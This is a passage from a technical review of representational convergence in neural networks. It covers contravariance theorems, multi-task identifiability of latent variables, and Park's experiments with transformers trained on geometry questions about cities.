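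This is convergence in content only. The translation can be any relabelling, so one agent might place three memory states at equal distances while another places them along a line, and the CKA between them could be below 1. Theorems about recovering the latent variables need further assumptions to constrain this geometry more. Nayebi also shows that when the bets fall into separate blocks, an agent with low regret must keep the distinctions relevant to every block in its memory. He calls this informational modularity, but the theorem doesn't determine whether different units serve different blocks.

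### Contravariance theory

Yamins and Nayebi go beyond relabelling to consider linear maps and then matches between single units. They study activity just before the nonlinear step, which is either a ReLU or a smooth version of it called softplus. Two networks are *weakly similar* at a layer if an affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) turns one network's activity into the other's without losing information. They are *strongly similar* if each unit has a counterpart in the other network whose activity is proportional to its own, for ReLU, or equal to it, for softplus.

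Weak similarity can turn into strong similarity because a ReLU bends a unit's response at zero. Suppose network A has units z₁ and z₂, while network B has units z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂. Before the ReLU, a linear map connects the two layers. After the ReLU, A's activity changes slope where z₁ = 0 or z₂ = 0, but B's changes slope where z₁ = −z₂ or z₁ = z₂. The next layer takes weighted sums, which can't move these bends. If the networks are also weakly similar at the next layer, and that layer uses the bends, then the bends must be in the same places in both networks, so the units must match.

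This removes much of the freedom in the linear example. A linear network can mix its units with Q and undo the mixing later, but a ReLU network generally can't undo it after the ReLU. A ReLU network can still multiply a unit by 100 and divide its outgoing weights by 100, so two layers can be strongly similar and have a CKA of 0.58. Yamins and Nayebi also prove that near-perfect CKA guarantees close weak similarity.

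The theory measures a task's difficulty by how many nonlinear units it requires. A ReLU unit, or axis, counts as used if the inputs fall on both sides of its zero point and the next layer gives it a nonzero weight. The *required used-axis budget*, m, is the smallest number of used axes in a given layer with which any network of the chosen architecture can reach a given loss. If two networks are weakly similar at that layer and the next, and their used axes bend in distinct places, then

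AxisAlign ≥ m/d,

where d is the number of units in network A's layer and AxisAlign is the share of them with an exact counterpart in network B. If a task requires 600 of a layer's 768 units, at least 78% of the units must match.

By the intersection argument, adding a task can't lower m, because any network that solves a longer list of tasks to a given loss on each also solves every shorter list inside it. But adding a task doesn't necessarily raise m either. On a bounded set of inputs, a ReLU network can compute any weighted sum with biases that keep all its units above zero, where they act linearly. The three road tasks are weighted sums, so they have m = 0, and adding more such tasks would leave m at 0. The guarantee grows only when new tasks require more nonlinear units.

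Real networks match only approximately, so Yamins and Nayebi also prove a soft version:

AxisAlign_θ ≥ m/d − (‖W‖ω + ω′)² / (κ²d).

AxisAlign_θ is the share of units that match to accuracy θ, where 1 is a perfect match. The errors of the affine maps at the two layers are ω and ω′, ‖W‖ is the size of network B's weights between them, and κ is a positive constant. As the errors shrink, the bound approaches m/d. However, the proof shows only that κ exists. Yamins and Nayebi haven't calculated it for any standard architecture, so the formula doesn't yet give the number of units that should match in a particular pair of trained networks.

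### How a match spreads backwards

The bound m/d assumes that two adjacent layers are already weakly similar. The "zippering" theorems assume this only for the final layer being compared. The name comes from a pattern in image classifiers trained from different random starts. Linear similarity between them is high before each nonlinear step, drops after it, and recovers at the next layer, like the teeth of a zip.

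Yamins and Nayebi prove that if every layer is minimal, meaning that each unit makes its own identifiable contribution, similarity at the end of the network forces strong similarity at each earlier layer in turn. The theorem allows exceptions, but they have zero volume among all possible weight settings. Two networks that compute the same outputs have the required similarity at the end, but two classifiers that only give the same labels may not, because the activity behind those labels can differ.

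The soft version is

AxisAlign_θ ≥ 1 − e² · (L₁L₂ … L_k)² / ((1 − θ)²d),

where e is a sufficiently small mismatch at the final layer, k is the number of layers the match travels back, and each L limits how much the mismatch can grow in one step. These limits exist under a further condition, that small changes in a layer's activity don't vanish on the way to the next.

How useful the theorem is depends heavily on L. For example, with 1,000 units in a layer, θ = 0.9, e = 0.05 and L = 2 throughout, at least 74% of the units must match five layers back. Ten layers back, the right-hand side is about −261, so the theorem guarantees nothing, although the units might still match for some other reason.

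### Do large networks meet the conditions?

Without hardness, m/d is small and most of a layer's units may have no counterpart. Without minimality, a network can contain duplicate units, unused units, or several layers that together compute the identity. Two networks could have such layers at different depths and produce the same outputs, but fail to match layer by layer. Minimality rules out most of these cases, and Yamins and Nayebi show that the rest are among the zero-volume exceptions.

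They expect m/d to be moderate or high in many trained networks. A network can have far more weights than it needs and still use most of the units in a given layer, so m should be compared with the layer's width. They note that vision transformers of a common size have layers only 768 and 3,072 units wide to represent a very broad set of visual features. They also argue that language models keep improving as their size increases, which suggests that the extra capacity is useful.

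This is a reasonable guess, but it isn't a measurement of m. The budget is a minimum over every network of the architecture, including ones that training would never find. Extra width may help because it makes a good solution easier to reach, even if a narrower layer could implement the same solution. Yamins and Nayebi suggest measuring the requirement directly, by narrowing layers and retraining or by removing units until performance drops. They list as an open question whether real networks and brains are minimal.

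It is also unclear how far the zero-volume exceptions can be ignored, because training doesn't choose weights evenly from all possible settings. In Ziyin and Chuang's linear networks, training selects matching solutions even though almost all solutions fail to match, so it can end up in a set with zero volume. That helps convergence in their model, but the same kind of bias could lead nonlinear networks to the exceptions. Yamins and Nayebi see no immediate reason to expect this and leave it for future work.

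In transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, each block reads from a running total called the residual stream and adds its results to it. Weak similarity can spread back through the residual stream, but its individual units needn't match. The stronger results apply inside the blocks, to the units of their ordinary nonlinear layers and to their attention heads, which combine information from different positions in the input. A test for matching single units in the residual stream could therefore fail even if the theory is right.

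The biggest gap between this theory and the Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that the theorems compare two solutions to the *same* task. That task can be a long list of smaller ones, but both networks must have the same list. Huh and colleagues' most striking examples are text and image models, whose tasks differ. Yamins and Nayebi regard the similarity of such models as a separate phenomenon, with mostly empirical support so far, and expect it to be weaker than the similarity between solutions to one hard task. The theorems also don't imply that a network shares units across the smaller tasks, because two networks that both keep separate units for each one can still be strongly similar.

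## Theory: when enough tasks reveal the variables behind the data

Two networks with different tasks can hold the same information if both sets of tasks depend on the same latent variables. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*, prove a result of this kind for systems that use noisy observations to answer several yes-or-no questions about D latent variables at once. If a system gives the correct probability of "yes" for each question, and the questions divide the space of variables in at least D independent directions, then its internal state must contain an estimate of all D variables.

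This theorem is about recovering the latent variables, and it has only a limited bearing on convergence. Any two such systems that receive the same observations hold the same estimate of these variables, even if their questions differ. But the theorem doesn't restrict what else they represent.

### How a probability becomes a distance

Let x be the list of D latent variables. The system receives t observations. Each one is x plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on every variable, passed through a function f that can be high-dimensional and strongly curved, like the road simulator's conversion of a road into pixels. The only requirement on f is that it never maps two different inputs to the same output. Task i asks whether

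a_i · x > b_i,

where a_i is a vector of length 1 at right angles to the task's boundary, and b_i sets the boundary's position.

Because of the noise, the system can't be certain which side of a boundary x is on. With no prior expectation about x, the best estimate is the average of the observations after undoing f. Call this average μ. The remaining uncertainty is a bell curve around μ with standard deviation σ/√t, so the correct probability of "yes" is

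p_i = Φ(d_i √t / σ),

where d_i is the distance from μ to the boundary (negative on the "no" side) and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Since Φ always rises, each probability corresponds to exactly one distance:

d_i = (σ/√t) Φ⁻¹(p_i).

A phone can work out its position from its distances to several masts, and distances to boundaries serve the same purpose here. Stack the vectors a_i as the rows of a table A. Then Aμ = d + b, and solving for μ gives the extraction formula

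μ = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ ( (σ/√t) Φ⁻¹(p) + b ).

The system computes p from its internal state, so that state must contain enough information to determine μ.

In the road simulator example, let the centre c be measured from the car and the width w from its average, with both scaled to run from −0.5 to 0.5. One task asks whether c is above 0 and another whether w is above 0, so the boundaries lie along the two axes and the formula reduces to μ = (σ/√t) Φ⁻¹(p). If σ = 0.2 and there have been four observations, σ/√t = 0.1. If the system then outputs 0.84 for the centre and 0.16 for the width, Φ⁻¹ gives about 1 and −1, and μ is about (0.1, −0.1).

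These two outputs also determine the correct output for every other linear task. Suppose a third task is to decide whether c − w/2 is above 0. The estimate is 0.15/√1.25 ≈ 0.134 from this task's boundary, so the only correct output is Φ(1.34) ≈ 0.91.

The formula contains Φ⁻¹, so it doesn't yet show that a linear probe could read μ. However, networks usually produce a probability by passing a number z through the sigmoid function, which has nearly the same shape as Φ. Vafidis and colleagues find that sigmoid(z) is close to Φ(0.59z), so z is almost proportional to the distance. The number z is also a weighted sum of the activity in the last hidden layer. In the example, an output of 0.84 means z = 1.66, and the linear estimate of the centre is 0.59 × 1.66 × 0.1, or 0.098.

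The theorem also shows that representations become disentangled when random tasks greatly outnumber the variables, meaning that the directions that read out different variables end up at right angles. With few tasks, the directions may not be at right angles. For example, if the two road tasks concern c and c − w/2, the directions for centre and width are about 48 degrees apart.

This part of the proof treats the internal state as the list of numbers that enter the sigmoids. The hidden layer one step earlier can still be stretched, as in the linear networks discussed above, so experiments have to test whether right angles appear there.

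### Why noise and independent boundaries are necessary

With only the centre task, an output of 0.84 places μ somewhere on a line 0.1 to one side of the boundary, and the width could be anything. A second task about whether c is above 0.2 wouldn't help, because its boundary is parallel to the first.

Without noise, the correct outputs are all 0 or 1. A road centred at 0.01 gets the same answer as one centred at 0.4, and the extraction formula is undefined because it multiplies zero by infinity. With two boundaries, the outputs then determine only which quadrant the road is in. Adding boundaries narrows down the road's position, but a network could still store that position as a lookup table.

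Very small amounts of noise cause nearly the same problem. With σ = 0.2 and 20 observations, σ/√t is about 0.045. A point 0.2 from a boundary then has a correct probability of about 0.999996, and a point 0.3 away is even closer to 1. A network would have to reproduce differences of a few parts in a million to keep the two distances apart.

The guarantee also depends on where the noise enters. In the proof, noise changes the latent variables before f acts on them. Vafidis and colleagues compare f to crumpling a sheet of paper. Noise before the crumpling moves a point along the sheet, but noise afterwards can push it off the sheet and next to a part that was far away when the sheet was flat. Noise in a camera's sensor enters after f, so the guarantee covers it only if it is small compared with the folds.

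### Simulations with continuous variables

Vafidis and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which update their activity as each observation arrives, on random linear tasks with two latent variables. The networks had 64 hidden units and received 20 noisy observations through a fixed random network that served as f. The training labels were yes or no, but the loss was lowest when the outputs were correct probabilities.

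Recovery was tested by fitting a linear probe on three quadrants of the latent space and evaluating it on the fourth. This is more demanding than an ordinary probe test, because a lookup table would fail it. With 24 tasks, the probe's median r² (the share of variance it explains) was 0.96 in the unseen quadrant, compared with 0.97 when it was trained on all four. Noise limits r² to about 0.976 after 20 observations, so the networks were close to the best possible result.

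Probe accuracy rose with the number of tasks, and the gap between seen and unseen quadrants shrank. With more latent variables, performance was poor with fewer tasks than variables and improved once there were at least as many tasks as variables. The angles between the recurrent networks' readout directions approached 90 degrees only when tasks greatly outnumbered variables.

GPT-2 transformers did better, with near-perfect recovery and nearly right angles once there were as many tasks as variables. Each had a single layer and 64 units and received the same streams of numbers as the recurrent networks, so these were not language models.

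More noise in training improved recovery, as the theory suggests. Networks that learned 3 tasks with extra noise recovered the variables as well as networks that learned 12 with less, even though their classification accuracy fell to the low 90s. Networks trained without noise did not form a continuous two-dimensional map of the variables. Recovery remained strong when the noise violated the proof's assumptions. The median r² fell only to 0.95 when the noise was correlated over time or had an asymmetric distribution.

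However, Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, had already found that networks could recover the latent variables well without noisy inputs. They used feedforward networks, which process each input in one pass, and five latent variables. They deliberately tangled the inputs, with about 4% of input units active at a time. After training, they fitted a linear classifier or a linear regression on one half of the latent space and tested it on the other. The table gives the number of training tasks at which each test passed a threshold.

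| Training tasks | Classifier above 90% correct | Regression r² above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear boundaries | 8 | 9 |
| Unequal numbers of "yes" and "no" | 9 | 9 |
| Each task applies only in part of the space | 14 | 14 |
| Each example has the answer to only one task | 11 | 14 |

Networks trained on one or two tasks kept little beyond what those tasks required. Even in the simplest case, they needed more than the five tasks that would be enough for an ideal system.

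Johnston and Fusi's explanation doesn't depend on noise. If P linear tasks all depend on D variables, their answers are correlated, and together they have only about as many dimensions as the smaller of P and D. Training strengthens a component of the hidden activity with that many dimensions. When P is larger than D, this component tends to reflect the latent variables themselves. The argument describes a tendency of training rather than a property of every perfect solution. The two results are compatible because noise is needed to guarantee a good representation, but ordinary training can find one without it.

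By the same explanation, extra tasks help only if they have a common structure. Johnston and Fusi divided the latent space into a grid and created each task by labelling the cells "yes" or "no" at random. Such tasks have almost nothing in common, so P of them require about P dimensions. Networks trained only on grid tasks did not recover the original variables, but networks also trained on 15 linear tasks recovered them well, even with more than 45 grid tasks.

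### When the network knows which task is coming

A network can also perform well on enough tasks and still not recover the variables. Vafidis and colleagues trained a recurrent network on two tasks, deciding whether x₁ is larger than x₂ and whether their sum is above 0. The two decision boundaries together span the plane. But this time a cue told the network which task to perform, and it had to answer only that one.

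The network developed a separate solution for each task in a different region of its activity space. One region apparently tracked the difference between the variables and the other tracked their sum, and a probe could not recover both variables. The theorem doesn't apply because the network never has to give both probabilities for the same input.

The networks in the last row of Johnston and Fusi's table also received the answer to only one task per example, but they had no cue and computed all the outputs every time. This suggests that the outcome depends on whether the network can determine in advance which information it won't need, rather than on how many answers it gets in training.

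Vafidis and colleagues argue that their theory requires only competence at many tasks, however a system acquired it, but their own experiment shows that this claim is too broad. A language model asked to translate a sentence also has a cue about which task comes next, so competence at many separate tasks doesn't by itself mean that the theorem applies to it.

### Categorical variables

Many variables, such as an object's shape, take one of a set of categories instead of a value on a scale. *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (Gutheil, Hitzginger and Legenstein, 2026) proves a stronger result for these variables by restricting the network's architecture. The last hidden layer consists of groups of units, and in each group only the unit with the strongest input is active. Suppose there are as many groups as variables, the group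 sizes match the numbers of categories, and the network gives correct probabilities on enough independent linear tasks. Then each group must represent one variable and each unit one category, although their order is arbitrary.

This rules out the stretching and mixing of units that the continuous case still allows. Two networks that meet the conditions would therefore have a CKA of 1, even if they were trained on different lists of tasks. However, much of this result comes from the architecture, because the designer has already specified how many variables there are and how many categories each one has.

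Gutheil and colleagues varied the number of tasks with five variables of five categories each, and trained five networks per setting.

| Tasks | Networks that solved every task perfectly | Of these, networks that recovered all variables |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 10 or 15 | 0 of 5 in each setting | – |
| 20 | 3 of 5 | 3 |
| 25 | 2 of 5 | 2 |
| 30 | 3 of 5 | 3 |

The condition calls for at least 25 tasks, one per category, but the success with 20 makes sense. Each of the five variables has five categories, and if four are absent, the fifth must be present. Each variable therefore has only four independent quantities, for a total of 20, so 20 tasks should be enough.

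The rows with fewer tasks are harder to interpret. None of those networks learned its tasks perfectly, although a shorter list of tasks is no harder to satisfy. Training through a winner-take-all layer is difficult, and a short list may provide too little training signal. The experiment therefore doesn't show what a perfect solution to 10 tasks would look like.

Networks also recovered the variables well under looser conditions. When the groups had more units than the variables had categories, four of five networks solved 50 tasks perfectly, and all four recovered every variable, often with several units for one category. On images of coloured shapes, three of five networks recovered all 29 categories, and the other two recovered 28 and 26. The image experiments used an extra penalty on the output weights, and recovery was weaker without it.

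### Related identifiability theorems

Results of this kind belong to the study of identifiability, which asks how far a model's behaviour determines its internal quantities. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove that two models with identical output probabilities have the same representation up to an invertible linear map. The models must compute the probability of label y for input x in the form

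p(y | x) ∝ exp( f(x) · g(y) ),

where f(x) is the activity in the last hidden layer and g(y) is a learned vector for each label. Image classifiers and GPT-style language models usually have this form.

The proof resembles the one about distances. For any two labels y and y′, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is (g(y) − g(y′)) · f(x). This number must be the same for two models with the same probabilities. If the layer has M units, then M independent pairs of labels give M equations, which determine one model's f(x) as a linear function of the other's. This requires at least M + 1 labels, so a layer of 768 units needs at least 769. A language model with tens of thousands of possible next words has enough, but many image classifiers do not.

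The theorem by Roeder and colleagues is about convergence, not latent variables. Two models could agree perfectly on labels that have no simple relation to how the data arose. Vafidis and colleagues add that relation by assuming that the tasks are linear in the latent variables, but their result about the rest of the layer is weaker. Their recurrent networks had 64 units and at most a few dozen outputs. With 24 outputs, at least 40 directions of hidden activity have no effect on any answer, and two networks could differ in those directions.

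Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022), in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, match single units to single variables using tasks that each depend on only a few variables. They require each task's output to use no more units than the number of variables the task depends on.

To see why this works, suppose a road network's two units hold c + w and c − w, where c is the centre and w is the width. A task that depends only on the centre has to add the two units, which breaks the limit of one unit per task. A network with one unit for c and one for w stays within the limit on both centre tasks and width tasks. The proof allows the latent variables to be correlated, but it assumes infinitely many tasks whose weights vary freely, a condition that no finite list of tasks meets.

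Vafidis and colleagues point out that they find disentangled representations without limiting which parts of the representation the outputs use. However, they use "disentangled" in a weaker sense than Lachapelle and colleagues, who require each unit to correspond to one variable. Vafidis and colleagues require only that each variable have its own direction, and single units in their trained networks responded to both variables. The table compares the four results.

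| Result | Main assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Roeder and colleagues | Same output probabilities; more labels than hidden units | Last hidden layers match up to a linear map |
| Lachapelle and colleagues | Infinitely many tasks on few variables each; outputs that read few units | One unit per variable |
| Vafidis and colleagues | At least D independent linear tasks at once; correct probabilities; noise | A linear probe can read an estimate of every variable |
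| Gutheil and colleagues | Correct probabilities; winner-take-all groups that match the variables | One unit per category |

### How far the theorem reaches

The intersection argument doesn't specify what the surviving representations have in common. The theorem does, but only because it fixes the latent variables in advance and defines the tasks directly on them. A task that is linear in centre and width is also linear in the left and right edges, so the tasks can't show that one pair of variables is more real than the other. A network recovers coordinates in which its tasks are simple. Whether these coordinates also describe the world depends on how the tasks relate to it, and Johnston and Fusi's grid tasks show what happens when that relation is arbitrary.

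Outside the laboratory, the number of latent variables is unclear too. Vafidis and colleagues suggest, by analogy, that next-word prediction could fit their framework, with the meaning of a sentence as the latent variable. Applying the theorem would require showing that the probability of each word depends on a few underlying quantities in roughly the way the proof requires. They also acknowledge that some problems may not break down into separate variables.

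The requirement that probabilities be correct is also demanding. Vafidis and colleagues show that if a system's errors are independent and average to zero, the error in the recovered position should shrink roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of tasks. But a network's errors on related tasks are unlikely to be independent, because the same hidden units contribute to many outputs. Small errors also matter much more when the system is nearly certain. With σ/√t = 0.1, changing an output from 0.999 to 0.9999 moves the estimate by 0.06, while the same change near 0.5 moves it by only 0.0002. A classifier can therefore be highly accurate and still estimate distance poorly.

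Within these limits, the theorem predicts that two networks with no task in common will hold the same latent variables if each network's tasks span them. The theorems about a shared task don't make this prediction. Park's experiments with city coordinates come close to testing it directly.

### Would limits on energy help or hurt?

Huh and colleagues worry that a system under pressure to be efficient may adopt a special-purpose shortcut if its task is narrow. Vafidis and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that the variety of tasks is the main cause of convergence, and that limits on energy could even help by removing activity that no task requires, leaving the simple features that different networks share.

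The two views mostly concern different situations. If a network only has to judge a road's width, pressure to save energy can lead it to drop the centre, as Huh and colleagues fear. If its tasks span both width and centre, it can't drop either without losing accuracy, so the savings have to come from elsewhere, such as the 40 unused directions in the example above.

Modest limits seem to do little harm. When Johnston and Fusi penalised activity in the hidden layer, the activity became much sparser, but the network recovered the latent variables only slightly less well. They didn't measure whether the penalty made separate networks more alike, though, and Vafidis and colleagues didn't test their suggestion experimentally. Braun and colleagues' results on linear networks are another reason for caution, because two efficient networks with different tasks can weight the same variables very differently.

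The theorem would also no longer apply if the limit were tight enough, because the proof assumes that the system gives the best possible answers, however much energy they take. A system that has to give up some accuracy to save energy may do best to ignore a variable that matters for only a few of its tasks.

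## Experiments: separate networks trained on different tasks about one world

Park's study, presented at ICML in 2026, is probably the most direct test of the Multitask Scaling Hypothesis so far. Park trained small transformers on one, two or three kinds of geometry question about cities, then compared networks that had no kind of question in common. Networks trained on two or three kinds were much more alike than those trained on one. The study is mainly about convergence between networks, but it also bears on recovery of the latent variables and, less directly, on sharing.

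### A world of 5,075 cities

The latent variables are the coordinates of 5,075 real cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. Park placed the cities on a plane, with x and y equal to ten times their longitude and latitude. Each city also has a random identification number that carries no information about its location. Seven tasks compute their answers from these coordinates.

| Task | Input | Answer |
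|---|---|---|
| Distance | Two cities | A number |
| Triangle area | Three cities | A number |
| Angle | Three cities | Degrees, from 0 to 180 |
| Compass | Two cities | One of eight directions |
| Inside | One city and a group | Whether the city lies within the group's outer boundary |
| Perimeter | A group of cities | A number |
| Crossing | Four cities | Whether two line segments cross |

A training example is a line of text such as `dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769`, which means the two cities are 76.9 degrees apart on the flat map. The network learns to predict each character in the line from the ones before it. It never receives coordinates, so it can answer a new question about city 865 only from what other lines imply about that city.

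Every network has six layers, each 128 units wide. To get a city's representation, Park recorded the activity at the last digit of its number and at the punctuation mark after it, which gives 256 values. The results below are for layer 5 unless another layer is named.

### What a single task produces

Networks trained on a single task arranged the cities very differently depending on the task. Park plotted the arrangements with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which activity varies most. The distance task produced thread-like structures, the angle task a two-dimensional sheet, the compass task separate clusters, and the inside task a diffuse cloud. These patterns were recognisable across three random seeds, although networks trained on the same task could differ considerably. The arrangement barely changed after the first 15% of training, though accuracy kept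 improving.

A linear probe could nevertheless read the coordinates from six of the seven networks, with r² close to 1. The exception was the network trained on crossing, which failed to learn its task. So the other six recovered the latent variables without converging on a common representation. CKA between networks trained on different tasks was as low as 0.48, and the distance networks were the least similar to the rest.

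Recovery from one task makes sense because Park's tasks are broad. A city's distance to each of the other 5,074 cities is a different function of its position, so "distance" is thousands of tasks by Vafidis and colleagues' definition. If the cities are sampled evenly, each appears in about 390 of a million distance questions.

It is harder to explain why the distance networks differ from the others. The distances between cities fix the whole map except for its position, rotation and reflection, none of which affect CKA. The inside task constrains the map much less, because stretching the map to twice its width wouldn't change any of the answers. If each network only stored a map that fitted its answers, the distance networks should have the most accurate one. The networks' geometry must therefore also depend on how they compute the answers, or on how training reaches a solution.

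### What happens with two or three tasks

Adding a second task made the networks much more alike. Park first compared seven selected pairs of tasks, some of which shared a task.

| Networks compared | Lowest average CKA at layer 5 |
|---|---|
| Different single tasks, excluding crossing | 0.48 |
| Different pairs of tasks | Above 0.84 |
| Same pair of tasks, different seeds | 0.89 |

Two networks with different pairs of tasks were therefore almost as similar as two networks with the same pair.

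To rule out an effect of shared tasks, Park then averaged CKA only over pairs of networks with no task in common. The average rose sharply from one task to two. In layers 4 to 6 it then stayed at about 0.85 with three tasks, while in layer 3 it was still rising. All three seeds showed this pattern. It also appeared when Park used every possible pair and triple of tasks for one seed, which gave 105 comparisons between two-task networks and 70 between three-task networks. Networks trained on the same tasks from different seeds also became more alike as the number of tasks rose.

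Park also trained one network on all seven tasks. Its main principal components looked like a world map, even without a probe to pick out the coordinates. This network learned the crossing task, as did every network trained on crossing and at least one other task. Park suggests that the other task builds coordinate information that crossing can then use. The reported rise in CKA is smaller if the single-task average excludes the network trained only on crossing, which failed to learn the task and had close to zero similarity to the others.

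Tasks within each network may also share a map. Park found that changing the task name had a negligible effect on a city's representation, even though the name comes before the cities and so the network could have kept a separate map for each task. The recurrent network that Vafidis and colleagues trained with a task cue did something similar to keeping separate maps. Silencing parts of Park's networks would be a stronger test of whether the tasks share one.

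### What the design rules out

Network size can't explain the result, because width and depth are the same in every condition. The known biases of CKA can't explain much of it either. With about 4,500 cities and 256 values per city, two unrelated networks should score at most about 0.05. Park compared corresponding layers rather than searching for the best match, so depth didn't inflate the scores. Shared inputs also appear to add little similarity. The network that failed to learn crossing received the same city numbers as the others, yet its CKA with them was near zero.

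Every run also had the same amount of training, 42 million rows. But each task had its own set of one million rows, so runs with more tasks had more distinct data.

| Tasks | Distinct rows | Passes through the data | Training rows per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 42 | 42 million |
| 2 | 2 million | 21 | 21 million |
| 3 | 3 million | 14 | 14 million |
| 7 | 7 million | 6 | 6 million |

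Park concludes that the diversity of tasks, and not just the quantity of data, drives the similarity. The evidence is that single-task networks also reach high accuracy. A more direct control would train single-task networks on two or three million distinct rows. I expect this would change little, because a million rows already contain a lot of information about each city and the single-task arrangements stabilize after about six passes, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

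A further question is what the rise in CKA consists of. A companion paper, *Multi-Task Pretraining Drives Representational Convergence*, reports that a linear map of the world exists in all the models, and that training on several tasks amplifies it until it dominates the principal components. Amplification can raise CKA without adding any shared information. Suppose each of two networks holds the same two coordinates, each with variance a, along with m directions of unrelated activity with variance 1. If all of these are uncorrelated, then

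CKA = 2a² / (2a² + m).

With m = 20, raising a from 3 to 8 takes CKA from 0.47 to 0.86, roughly the change that Park observed.

The experiment therefore supports the Multitask Scaling Hypothesis's prediction better than its explanation. Huh and colleagues propose that more tasks shrink the set of competent representations, but more tasks might instead change which one training favours, as a redundant task does in Braun and colleagues' linear networks. Stitching can undo the amplification, so it could help to tell these possibilities apart. If single-task networks already stitch together well, the extra tasks have mostly changed what the networks emphasise.

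Park acknowledges that the study covers only one architecture and one modality and uses small networks. The tasks are also unusually closely related, because all seven are geometric functions of the same two coordinates. One map is therefore useful for all of them. The tasks that text and image models learn don't share a set of variables that an experimenter chose in advance.

### A similar test with permutations

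The closest study to an independent replication found much lower similarity. In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained four-layer transformers on properties of permutations, which are orderings of the numbers from 1 to n. One property is the number of descents, or places where the next number is smaller. The ordering 3, 1, 4, 2 has two descents.

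Networks trained on a single property had an average CKA of 0.14 if their properties had a known mathematical relation, and 0.09 if they didn't. Even unrelated activity could score up to about 0.06 with this many units and inputs. In a separate experiment, networks trained on four properties each, with none in common, averaged between 0.27 and 0.36. This rise is in the direction Park found, but the scores are far below 0.85.

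Several differences could explain the gap. Meng and colleagues used 1.28 million training examples per run, about a thirtieth of Park's total, and the intersection argument applies only to networks that have learned to do their tasks well. A permutation of 30 numbers also has much more structure than a pair of coordinates, so two sets of four properties may depend on different aspects of it. If so, a handful of tasks is enough for convergence in a simple world but not in a richer one.

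It is also unclear how much the relation between tasks matters. Increasing the number of related properties across two networks from zero to four steadily raised their CKA in only one of 12 sets of networks. The result was clearer when Meng and colleagues transformed one network's input to match the relation between the tasks. For example, the descents of a permutation correspond to a property called recoils in its inverse, the permutation that undoes it. When a descents network received a permutation and a recoils network received its inverse, CKA was higher than when the recoils network received the original permutation or an irrelevant transformation. The same was true of all eight related pairs, each with its own correct transformation.

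The average r² of linear probes for properties absent from training rose from 0.21 with one training property to 0.31 with eight, then levelled off at 0.30 with 16. An untrained network scored 0.22, so training on one property added nothing by this measure. Training on more properties made the others easier to read, but linear probes still left most of the variation unexplained.

### Adding 100 invented cities

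Park next tested whether the seven-task network could add new cities to its map. Park placed 100 invented cities, called Atlantis, in the Atlantic Ocean and fine-tuned the trained network, meaning trained it further, on 100,000 questions about them. The learning rate was 30 times smaller than before. The data also included 20,000 of the original questions to prevent forgetting, and a few examples of every task without Atlantis.

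In the simplest version, all the Atlantis questions came from one task, and Park tested the network on Atlantis questions from all seven. If the network had placed the new cities on the map that its tasks share, learning their distances should also have taught it their compass directions. The score is 0 if performance on Atlantis hasn't improved and 1 if it matches performance on ordinary cities. For tasks with numerical answers,

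score = log(E₀ / E) / log(E₀ / E₁),

where E₀ is the error on Atlantis before fine-tuning, E is the error afterwards and E₁ is the original network's error on ordinary cities. If these were 1,000, 100 and 10, the score would be 0.5.

The resulting table of scores, which Park calls a generalisation matrix, was very uneven. Fine-tuning on angles substantially improved performance on every task, while fine-tuning on distances helped only with distances. The more fine-tuning on a task helped with other tasks, the less that task tended to benefit from fine-tuning on them, although this pattern was noisy.

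The scores also correlated with CKA between the single-task networks, which is strange because the network in this test had learned all seven tasks together. Park calls a task *divergent* if networks trained on it alone have low CKA with networks trained on other tasks. Distance is the clear example.

### How the distance task does harm

Park then fine-tuned the network on each of the 21 possible pairs of tasks. The two sets of questions don't contradict each other, so a reasonable expectation is that the network will do as well on each test as it did with the better of the two tasks alone. In symbols, this "best-teacher" rule is

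score(j and k together) = max(score(j), score(k)).

For example, if training on angle questions alone gives a compass score of 0.8 and training on distance questions alone gives 0.1, training on both should give 0.8.

Pairs that included distance repeatedly fell short of this expectation, and all the clearly degraded results involved distance. Adding correct distance questions could therefore make the network worse at using the new cities than training on the other task alone. The effect also appeared in a network twice as wide, with about four times as many weights, so lack of capacity is an unlikely cause.

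Park fitted a linear probe to the representations of 4,000 ordinary cities and used it to read the positions of the Atlantis cities. The position errors were nearly ten times larger when the fine-tuning data included distance questions than when it didn't. In plots, the badly placed cities lay off the surface formed by the others. A network that had Atlantis in its data from the start positioned those cities as accurately as any others, so their location in the ocean did not cause the errors.

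Park explains this by distinguishing the forward pass, in which a network computes its answer, from the backward pass, in which training computes changes to the weights. Park concludes that "modularity in the forward pass does not imply modularity in the backward pass". A network can use one map for all its tasks, yet training on one of those tasks may not update that map.

This could happen if the network's activity for a city has one part that holds the city's position on the map and another that affects only the distance output. Training can reduce distance errors by changing either part. If it mostly changes the second, the network will give correct distances for the new city while its compass and angle outputs still rely on a wrong position. Park proposes that distance training uses such "hidden spaces", but hasn't identified the mechanism and describes the evidence as correlational.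 The general claim about divergent tasks also rests largely on a single task.

The distance task does no comparable harm when networks are trained on it from the start. Networks trained from scratch on pairs that include distance have high CKA with the others, and the seven-task network learned distance along with the other six tasks. The result therefore limits what convergence implies about later learning, but it is not evidence against convergence itself.

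### Similar training, different readiness to learn

In a follow-up study, *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) found that networks trained on the same seven tasks can still differ in important ways. They trained 278 networks, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each one on a new task, the signed angle between two line segments. The fine-tuning questions used either only cities in the Americas or only cities elsewhere, while the test mixed the two groups.

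The networks' losses before fine-tuning were within 5% of each other, but their accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Answers within 10 degrees counted as correct, and chance accuracy was 0.06. In a random sample of 43 networks, each fine-tuned ten times, the original seed accounted for 74% of the variation in accuracy.

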